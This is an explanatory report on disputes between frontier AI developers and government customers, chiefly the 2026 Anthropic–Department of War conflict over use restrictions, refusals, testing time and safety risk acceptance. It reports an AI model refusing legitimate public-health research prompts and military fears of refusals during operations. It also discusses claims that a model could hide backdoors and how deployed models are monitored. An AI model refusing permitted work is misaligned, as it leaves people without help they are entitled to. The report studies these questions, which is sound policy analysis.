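# How AI Developers Can Handle Conflicts with Government Customers over Safety and Capability

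## What developers and government customers disagree about

Governments, especially their defence departments, buy artificial intelligence from private companies that also sell it to the public. The products at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which can write software, sift intelligence reports and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are among the American companies that train them. In this report, the developer is the company that trains and sells the model, and the government customer is the agency that buys or uses it, directly or through another firm.

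The customer often wants more capability, fewer restrictions or faster delivery than the developer thinks safe. Such disputes have long been part of weapons and space programmes. In AI they became front-page news in early 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, fell out with the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The dispute is unusually well documented because it went to court and the emails became public, but a single, bitter case may not be typical.

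### How a model reaches a government user

The simplest route is a direct agreement between an agency and a developer. In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO (2025), the awards were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question.

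The $200 million in OpenAI's June 2025 award was a ceiling, and the department committed just under $2 million of it at signing (Breaking Defense, 2025). The contract database HigherGov lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for the same agreement, with the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. A developer that refuses a term may therefore risk far less money under the agreement itself than the ceiling suggests.

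DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* noted that OpenAI's award was an other transaction agreement, a US agreement used mostly for prototypes that falls outside most ordinary procurement rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress, says the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate the terms. A project usually qualifies by including a company that does not normally do defence work. If a prototype was awarded competitively and succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company the production work without a new competition. The Pentagon's spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and GAO warned that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. Because the terms are open, a developer can write in a use restriction,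 a term that forbids a named use, but the customer can just as freely write in a right to every lawful use.

An agency can also buy a model as ordinary commercial software. Under the Defense Department's procurement regulation, DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy*, it then takes the licence that the seller customarily gives the public, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or does not satisfy user needs. A companion rule, *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, limits the government to the rights in the licence, and officials who need more have to negotiate for them. By default, then, the limits in the developer's public licence also apply to the government. The exception for user needs can cause disputes, because an official can fairly argue that a licence forbidding weapons work does not meet the needs of a defence department.

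Claude mostly reached the US military indirectly. A prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government, builds the model into its own product, and a cloud provider hosts it. The department has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, through partner platforms since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One of these platforms is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. The Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Anthropic's models also reach the UK Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir.

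Each link in this chain further separates the developer from the use of its model. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the model is running on the department's systems. The chain also raises the question of who is responsible for whose compliance. In a draft clause for civilian purchases, the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, proposed making the contractor responsible for the compliance of an AI developer that never signed the contract. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* adds that the contractor would also have to license the system for "any lawful Government purpose", which the draft does not define.

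### Three layers of protection

Developers guard against misuse and error in three ways. They train the model to follow human intentions and refuse some requests. They run filters and monitoring software that watch for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes block it. And they publish a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do. The commercial version of Claude has all three. Claude Gov has much less protection, according to findings by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which relied largely on Anthropic declarations that the government did not contest. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy. Apart from the model's training, the contract was therefore nearly the only safeguard Anthropic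 had, which helps explain why both sides fought so hard over a few lines of it.

### Three kinds of conflict

Conflicts over permitted uses draw the most attention. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic that it would add Claude to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, only if Anthropic dropped all its use restrictions. Anthropic's policy for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

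The government has a good case here. Commanders and ministers answer to voters, legislatures and courts for what the armed forces do, and a supplier's executives do not. A department that plans operations around a tool also needs to know that the tool's terms will not get in the way halfway through. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research, put it bluntly on CNBC in November 2026: "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" (His complaint, in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), was that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two prohibitions the district court recorded as the sticking point.)

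Anthropic based its case on knowledge of its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The weapons argument is mainly about reliability, so better models and more testing could in principle settle it, but the surveillance argument is mostly about gaps in the law, which testing cannot close.

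Other conflicts concern the model's design, especially its refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A disease researcher's question about a pathogen can look a lot like a terrorist's. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals judges who later ruled for the government relied in part on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently this one. The Department of War feared that a model would refuse in the middle of an operation, when lives depend on the answer and a refusal could do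 far more harm than in a laboratory.

The remaining kind of conflict is over time for testing. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use at the Defense Department, cloud providers and the department itself run security tests and evaluations. Since January 2026, the department has wanted its users to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those evaluations, so the time pressure falls first on the customer's own testers. Some critics think the checks were already inadequate. Experimental and research contracts may not require test and evaluation. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf argued that the department's frontier AI projects need such checks anyway, because their stated purpose is to address critical national security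 challenges.

It is useful to distinguish these conflicts because they have different remedies. If a model refuses too much, the developer can often retrain it or supply a version made for the customer. Disputes about testing are about schedules and money. A disagreement about permitted uses may be resolved only by a contract term that both sides can accept, or by ending the relationship.

### What the customer wants: the memorandum of 9 January 2026

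Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set out the department's AI priorities in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In one of the two passages that bear most directly on developers, he gives his acquisition chief an order to be carried out within 180 days, by 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. This language lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's usage policy forbids. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog, the department had not yet released the contract wording when the note was written.

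In the other passage, Hegseth writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean getting a model to do what its makers and users intend. Rosen reads the sentence as a decision to press ahead even where safeguards are incomplete.

The rest of the memorandum follows from that choice:

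- The 30-day target for new models becomes a "primary procurement criterion", so a developer that holds its government version back for more testing may lose the sale.
- Hegseth lists test and evaluation, along with certification and contracting, among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The department may not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and officials have 90 days to devise benchmarks for objectivity. This reaches past the contract into how developers train their models.
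- Program managers must insist on modular systems whose parts other companies can replace without the prime contractor's help. A customer that can swap one model for another has less reason to put up with a supplier's conditions.

The argument for speed is a serious one. If a rival's forces plan faster because they have better models, soldiers may die because of caution that seemed responsible, and a department that waits for perfect systems will wait forever. But Hegseth assumes that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment without estimating either risk, and he applies that judgment to every use. His seven flagship projects range from GenAI.mil, a general assistant for three million staff, to "Agent Network", which covers everything from battle management to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike. Imperfect alignment does little harm when a model is formatting a memo, but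 it is much harder to believe that the same judgment holds when a model is helping to carry out a strike.

President Trump's directive of June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), still orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but it also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and holds commanders accountable for civil liberties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats it as part of a turn towards caution. However, the directive also made the terms tougher for suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject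 to waivers of up to a year.

### From Project Maven to December 2026

- 2018: Google's work on Project Maven, the Defense Department's programme to bring AI into the military, sets off protests and resignations among its staff. In June Google says it will not renew the contract.
- June and July 2025: The department makes its awards of up to $200 million each. The developers' own rules still apply. OpenAI states that every use must fit its usage policies, which at the time forbid the development or use of weapons, and by Rosen's account the administration accepts Anthropic's restrictions as well.
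- 9 January 2026: Hegseth issues the strategy memorandum.
- 27 February 2026: Negotiations with Anthropic having failed, President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months for the Defense Department to phase them out. Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation, a finding that bars a supplier from certain national security procurements, and formally issues it on 3 March under two separate statutes. OpenAI, meanwhile, accepts an any-lawful-use clause alongside some negotiated safeguards.
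- August and September 2026: A federal court in California rules one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upholds the other, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.
- December 2026: Anthropic remains shut out of Defense Department contracts, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors relying on its models face legal risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks likely. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Michael said that the department does not use Claude for "war activities".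 The break was never complete, however: in April news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the same department, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work.

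## Deciding whose decision it is

A developer that refuses a customer's request may be objecting that the model cannot do the job reliably, that nobody has tested the model enough to know, or that nobody should do the job at all, however good the model gets. People tend to fail to separate these objections in a heated meeting, and the customer then answers whichever one is easiest to dismiss.

A good way to tell these claims apart is to ask what would change the developer's mind. If the concern is reliability, a better model or a narrower task would resolve it. If the concern is a lack of testing, test results would settle it, and they may show that the model was already fine. Neither would resolve an objection of principle, which only an argument or perhaps a new law could change. The developer's authority also differs between the claims. It knows a lot about how its model fails, but it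 has no special standing on how much surveillance a free country should accept.

Confusing moral objections with doubts about reliability wastes the customer's time and damages its trust. Suppose a developer calls its model unreliable when its real objection is moral. The customer works on reliability for a year, comes back, hears a new objection and reasonably concludes that the developer had been dishonest from the start.

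### What Anthropic was claiming

Anthropic gave a mixture of reasons for its two restrictions. On lethal autonomous warfare, it mostly argued that its models were not reliable enough. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes an email of 15 January 2026 in which Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. In his public statement of 26 February, he again wrote of what "today's technology" can safely do, which leaves open the possibility that future technology could safely do more.

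The surveillance restriction rested on at least three arguments. The main one was that the law has a gap. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about people, and this may be legal partly because no staff could ever read them all, but a model can. The second argument was about reliability. Anthropic claimed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The third was a matter of principle. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

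The argument from outdated law is unusual for a claim of principle, because it is a reason for the government to hold off only until lawmakers have dealt with the matter.

Even the weapons restriction rested partly on values. Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. The department could fairly ask whether any test result would have persuaded Anthropic to lift the restriction.

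Other people defend the same two limits without mentioning reliability. Payne's *Catholic Moral Theologians Urge Federal Court To Support ‘Clear Boundaries’* describes a brief from scholars who argue that autonomous weapons shift responsibility from people to machines and that mass surveillance violates human dignity. Their objection to autonomous weapons would apply equally to a perfectly accurate one.

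Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, seems to have heard an argument closer to the theologians' than to the one in Amodei's emails. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) reprints part of a podcast interview in which Michael recalls Anthropic's people invoking their moral values and the "Claude constitution", a document Anthropic uses to train the model's character. He replied, "What about our Constitution?" Yet Anthropic had said it would not necessarily train its military models on that document, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out. The two sides may have spent part of the winter arguing about different things. The emails are better evidence than a podcast recorded later, though a chief executive writing to a customer is likely to give the most tactful version of his views.

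### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The language is overheated, but most people in a democracy accept the underlying principle. Amodei does too, and wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He and Hegseth disagree about whether a use restriction amounts to a veto.

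Michael thinks it obviously does. He says Boeing and Lockheed don't tell the department where to fly the planes it buys from them. CDR Salamander, a military blogger who served at coalition headquarters in Kabul, compares the restrictions to the "national caveats" that allied governments put on their troops in Afghanistan. He describes a district where planners could send only 100 of the 2,500 coalition soldiers on combat missions. If every software supplier attached its own conditions, a commander would have to plan around all of them.

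Someone also has to interpret a rule, and during an operation it matters a great deal who does. Michael says he asked Anthropic about a hypersonic missile that leaves two minutes to respond, and that the answer was "call me". He adds that Anthropic later denied this. In a sworn declaration, he places the exchange at a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the department to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the offer to grant exceptions by phone was worse than the rule itself, because it would put the developer inside the operation. Under a flat prohibition, a commander at least knows in advance what he cannot count on.

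Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic itself put these reports before the court. It suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the department before the break that he had no objection. Even so, an officer who learns that a supplier is asking questions about a raid may wonder what the supplier will do during the next one.

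The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that a company's power to withhold or alter technology in military systems is a risk whatever the company's motives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, its senior fellow Joel Thayer (2026) says that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute has also used Anthropic's own warnings against it. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that the institute's November brief cites the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose. Presumably the argument is that a private firm should not control such a dangerous technology.

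In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court held that balancing the risks of new technology is part of the Secretary's job, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026).

But the comparison with aircraft only partly holds. Boeing does not choose the destination, but an aircraft maker tells buyers how fast the plane can safely fly and how much it can carry, and no air force calls that a veto. An AI developer that says its model is unreliable for a task is doing something similar. One that objects on principle is much closer to giving an opinion about the destination. The Afghan comparison is also imperfect, because elected governments, not companies, imposed those caveats. Still, it shows that commanders will work with restricted help when the help is worth having.

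### The case for the seller

Companies often turn down business, and a refusal to sell is not normally seen as an attempt to command the army. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one. The district court treated the department's freedom to choose its vendor as undisputed. So Thayer, Anthropic and the judge all accept that either side may refuse to do business with the other, but they disagree about whether a company may remain a supplier while keeping its limits.

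At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. That would have denied Anthropic even the right to decline the work, a right that Thayer grants.

TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which speaks for four technology trade groups, notes that Congress has for over thirty years told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. This saves development costs and time, but commercial products come with commercial terms. The brief argues that if an agency can turn a dispute over those terms into a national security finding, companies will be less willing to sell to it. The trade groups' members sell to the government, so they have an interest in keeping control of their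 terms. Their argument is also weaker than it seems, because the department's own procurement rules make an exception for licences that do not meet its needs.

The seller's other argument is that it knows the product. The lawyer Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts should defer to genuine national security judgments but not to pretexts. The people who trained a language model have much of the expertise on how it fails. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies told the district court that punishing Anthropic would chill debate among the people best placed to understand the technology.

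Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so it does not know the mission, the enemy or what the troops would do without the model. Knowing how the model fails gives a developer good grounds to estimate how often a use will go wrong, but much weaker grounds to forbid that use.

### The case for leaving it to legislatures

Abiri, a law professor, thinks the disputed decision belongs to neither side. He argues that whether to use AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other big AI company has, and he takes this as evidence for his position. By multiple accounts, Claude was the main AI tool at US Central Command during the strikes on Iran, and it stayed in use after the president's ban because the military could not easily remove it. A contract looks like a poor way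 to settle the matter if neither a determined company nor a presidential order could quickly change what the model was doing.

He also distinguishes transparency from legitimacy. Anthropic publishes its values in great detail, but this does not make it answerable to the people those values affect. In 2023, the company tried another approach, working with a non-profit to ask a representative sample of about a thousand Americans for principles to guide a model. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and a model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions with no loss of performance. This is encouraging, but writing principles for a chatbot is very different from writing the law on targeting.

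Abiri's argument is also awkward for the government, because Hegseth ordered the any-lawful-use clause by memorandum, without legislative debate. A secretary who answers to an elected president has more democratic authority than a company's chief executive, but considerably less than a statute. The clause also adds no protection beyond existing law, so it permits new kinds of surveillance that the law doesn't address.

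The weakness of leaving the decision to the legislature is that Congress may take years to pass a law, and the department will not wait that long. Someone has to decide what happens in the meantime. The department treats the lack of a law as permission, while Anthropic treats it as a reason to wait. The position offers no way to choose between them, and Abiri admits that the form of the public institutions he wants is unsettled.

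### A supplier the state can replace

Another answer is to make the supplier's opinion matter less. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should keep control of the decisions an AI system supports, whoever built the model. By "decision sovereignty" they mean control over six things:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles which task
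- when to upgrade or go back to an earlier version
- what the system refuses and when it escalates to a human
- the logs
- the final approval of any action

A supplier can erode the government's control without meaning any harm. It can build refusals into the model or its terms, change the model's behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw. It may also be the only party able to explain why the model refused something. More subtly, officers can gradually get used to what the model will and won't do, until the supplier's rules feel like the natural way to work.

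As a remedy, Wei and Shu propose treating each model as one component of a larger system. Models produce analysis in a common format, and state-owned software assigns the tasks, enforces the limits and requires a person to approve anything consequential. They would judge a purchase by whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, pulled out or failed certification.

The paper is conceptual, with no experiment, and one author belongs to an institute named after the framework it promotes. Its design also has a gap, because software around a model can add limits but cannot remove a refusal that the developer trained in. The state therefore still needs another model that will do the task. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) suggests open-weight models, whose internal parameters (weights) anyone can download. A government that holds the weights can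 run and retrain the model regardless of the vendor's policy.

The department was not in that position in early 2026. Michael says it was "single-threaded" on one vendor and needed time to bring in others. According to TechNet, companies can't replace Claude just by uninstalling it, because they have used it to write code throughout their products and often can't tell which lines it wrote.

A supplier that the state can replace in a few weeks has a right to leave but no veto. So the government's complaint about vetoes is stronger the more dependent it has let itself become on a supplier, and its own push for modular systems with replaceable parts would weaken the complaint over time.

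Replacing a developer's model with another settles some of the developer's objections better than others. If Anthropic objects because Claude cannot do a job reliably, it has no reason to mind when the department finds a model that can. But if Anthropic thinks nobody should do the job, the replacement only ends Anthropic's own involvement, since the job still gets done.

### Who knows, who is harmed, who answers

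Each of these positions is partly right, and how right depends on the claim at issue. It helps to ask who has the information to judge the claim, who suffers if the judgment is wrong, and who has to answer for it.

Anthropic's claim that Claude is not ready to run a weapon by itself is a claim about reliability. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes such use as the model identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for attack hold, and launching the strike. Anthropic knows how the model tends to fail, and the department knows the weapon, the sensors and the battlefield, so neither can judge alone. Soldiers and civilians suffer from a mistake, and commanders answer for it. This favours having the developer report how often and in what conditions the model fails, and having an official who will answer for the result decide, preferably in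 writing, whether to accept that risk. The government's position on this kind of claim is therefore fairly strong, though it does not follow that the developer must sell.

Michael's examples show the limits of the questions. In one, a swarm of drones approaches a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI tells the decoys from the real threats and aims a laser. By his account, Anthropic said it could work on that one. A model that misidentifies one object in fifty would be appalling at choosing targets in a city, but it might be far better than nothing against the swarm. Whether a model is reliable enough always depends on the alternative. The questions do not settle where defending a base ends and attacking begins. They also do little for foreign civilians, who may suffer most and to whom neither the Pentagon nor the developer answers.

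A claim about testing might concern a new Claude model that the department wants in use within 30 days. Because Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, it trains a new model that completely replaces the old one, and earlier test results may not carry over. The department's evaluators give the new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. At first nobody knows how well the new model will do the department's work, and the department is best placed to find out. Its staff will rely on the model, and its officials approve it. On most of the questions, then, the decision belongs to the customer, and the developer must say plainly what it has seen go wrong and what it has not checked.

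The department has argued that it cannot really know what it is buying. In his March memo Michael called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The district court noted that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own tests would miss them. The appeals court was more sympathetic to the department, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot stay forever with models "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the court. If Michael is right, the official who approves the model does not know what he is approving, so holding him accountable achieves little. Someone with more access than the customer and less at stake than the developer would have to examine the model.

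Mass surveillance of Americans is the hardest case, because the people it harms are not party to the contract and may never learn that it happened. Unlike the agency, the developer does not know what data is being collected, although it may understand better than most legislators what a model can extract from large numbers of records. Officials answer to Congress, the courts and voters, but people cannot easily sue or vote over something they have not heard of. Anthropic answers to its customers and, since it went public in November 2026, to ordinary shareholders, but neither group represents the people under surveillance.

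The case for legislation is strongest here, and the case for deferring to the department is weakest. Two civil liberties groups share Anthropic's worry, and in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and CDT asked to file a brief on its side. But Anthropic's main argument was that the law had not caught up, and that argument would no longer apply if Congress debated the matter properly and then authorised the surveillance. The theologians would still object. Anthropic's talk of red lines suggests that it would too, while the emails about outdated law suggest that it might not. A developer in this position should decide whether it would still object before the negotiations start, because the customer is entitled to ask.

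## Getting a safety risk accepted by a named official

US weapons programmes already have a routine for dealing with a developer's worry that its model will sometimes fail. Engineers write the danger down, rate it and reduce it as far as they reasonably can. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk, a step called risk acceptance. Worse ratings require more senior officials. The routine suits a developer that doubts its model's reliability but agrees that the government should decide, because it replaces an argument about whether the model is "ready" with a rating and a named official who accepts the risk.

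The routine comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The standard is still current. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, lists Change 1 of 27 September 2023 as the latest version, and a Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May still refers to it. In 2024 a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and a briefing in the archive of NDIA, a defence industry association, outlined plans for an 882F and then an 882G. Neither seems to have come out by December 2026.

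### From hazard to signature

The process has eight steps. The contractor and the programme manager (the government official running the programme) first write down how they will manage hazards. They then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the way people will operate the system and the setting they will use it in. They rate each hazard, list possible fixes, apply the ones they choose and check that they work. An official then accepts the remaining risk. The programme office keeps monitoring the hazards afterwards, and if one turns out worse than expected, the office seeks a new signature.

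The official must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard, including people taking part in tests. The department has required this since March 2007, according to another NDIA briefing. Every hazard also goes into a tracking system that both the government and the contractor can open, where a developer's warning is much harder to lose than in an email.

The 2012 text has four grades of severity:

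- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000.
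- **Negligible:** anything less.

Engineers combine the severity with a probability to get the risk level:

| Probability | Example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
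| Remote | 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "Eliminated", covers hazards that no longer exist. The example figures come from an optional appendix. The mandatory text defines the levels in words, which programmes may use when they have no good data.

The standard leaves the choice of signatory to the department's acquisition rules. Under the long-standing rule, the top acquisition executive of the Army, Navy or Air Force signs for High risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, signs for Serious risks, and the programme manager signs for Medium and Low ones. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users, equal in rank to the signatory, must formally agree first. This is sensible because users bear much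 of the danger and know what they would lose without the system, but nobody has to agree on behalf of the civilians near a target.

Fixes are also ranked. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design change that makes the accident rarer or milder, a device that interrupts it, and a warning. Signs, procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a hazard could kill. A developer's usage policy belongs in this last group because it is a set of instructions that the customer might not follow. So does a promise that an officer will check the model's output, unless the system forces the check.

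### One wrong label in 2,000

Suppose a model helps staff choose targets by sorting through images and reports and nominating sites to strike. Once in every 2,000 nominations, it labels a protected site, such as a hospital, as a military target. For simplicity, assume nobody catches the mistake and the strike goes ahead. The strike kills people, so the severity is Catastrophic.

One in 2,000 is 0.0005, which falls in the Remote band. A Catastrophic and Remote hazard is a Serious risk, so the programme executive officer signs to accept it.

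If the model makes the mistake once in 500 nominations, the probability is 0.002, which counts as Occasional. The risk is now High, and the decision goes up to the service's acquisition executive. This seems about right, since the model is four times worse.

At the earlier error rate of one in 2,000, the expected number of wrong labels over 10,000 nominations is 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 99.3%. That probability is classed as Frequent, which makes the risk High. The acquisition executive therefore has to sign instead of the programme executive officer, even though the model's error rate has not changed.

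The standard's appendix defines frequency as the number of accidents over "a specified exposure", and it suggests missile firings, flight hours, years of service or the life of one item, among others. The programme can therefore choose which count to use, as long as it documents its definition. Missile firings are a fair precedent for counting per nomination. However, the mandatory definitions in words refer to the life of an item or to a whole fleet. If the item is one version of the model, and it makes 10,000 nominations before a newer version replaces it, then five wrong labels fit the definition of Probable, "will occur several times in the life of an item", which also gives a High risk. Counting over the model's life therefore seems closer to the mandatory text, and it is certainly closer to what a commander would want to know.

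The numbers also have little scientific basis. According to an older NDIA briefing on their origin, a committee chose them, and it skipped from one in 1,000 to one in a million because it had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten at each step. The Remote band is therefore so wide that a model that errs once in 2,000 nominations gets the same rating as one that errs once in 900,000.

This can hide real improvements. Suppose a human reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong labels. The error rate drops to one in 20,000, which prevents most of the deaths, but the risk per nomination is still Serious. Over 10,000 nominations, the chance of at least one wrong strike is still about 39%, so that rating does not change either. To lower the rating over 10,000 nominations to Serious, the error rate would have to fall below roughly one in ten million, and demonstrating a rate that low would take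 an impractical number of tests.

A developer that reports a failure rate should therefore always state the rate's unit and ask how often the customer expects to use the model. Otherwise someone else will choose the unit, perhaps based on which official would then have to sign to accept the risk.

### How the standard treats software

The standard does not let programmes rate software on severity and probability alone. Estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best", according to the text, and past data on other software doesn't help much. Programmes instead combine severity with how much control the software has. The result determines how much analysis and testing they must do, and what risk level they must record if they skip it. For software whose failure could kill someone, the requirements are:

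| Category | What the software does | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth | High |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | Same as above | High |
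| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person or another system to complete the command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth | Serious |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who does not have to act to prevent an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth | Medium |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing dangerous and supplies no safety information | None | None |

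The category of the target-nominating model depends largely on how people check its nominations. If several independent checks stand between a nomination and a strike, the model fits category 3. If one tired officer approves a long list under time pressure, the backups are mostly a formality, and category 2 is more accurate. A model that launches the strike itself is in category 1.

Military doctrine may be moving models up this table. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting manual that the department revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The manual says humans initiate actions today and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The department replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.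 Both can be true because the manual is partly about the future. But a person who only monitors has less time to catch a wrong label than one who must start the action.

The rule on incomplete work matters a great deal for frontier models. Engineers can read the code that runs a language model, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet analyse those numbers the way an engineer analyses a flight-control program. Read literally, the standard therefore makes almost any deadly use of such a model in categories 1 and 2 a High risk by default. The programme manager has to document a choice between paying for the missing analysis and preparing a formal acceptance of a High risk. Emil Michael's description of Claude as a "black box" supports this reading, although he meant it as a complaint about Anthropic.

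This is probably the most useful part of the standard for a developer. The developer only has to point out that the required analysis does not exist, rather than prove that its model is dangerous, which it often can't do without seeing the mission.

However, the standard binds a programme only if the contract requires it. A developer that sells through a prime contractor, or under an other transaction agreement, may find that the contract does not include it. The standard does cover commercial software and calls for programmes to pass the relevant requirements down to vendors, so a developer can reasonably ask the prime contractor for access to the hazard record.

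### The senior review for autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires another set of signatures for autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The current text dates from January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls it the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original.

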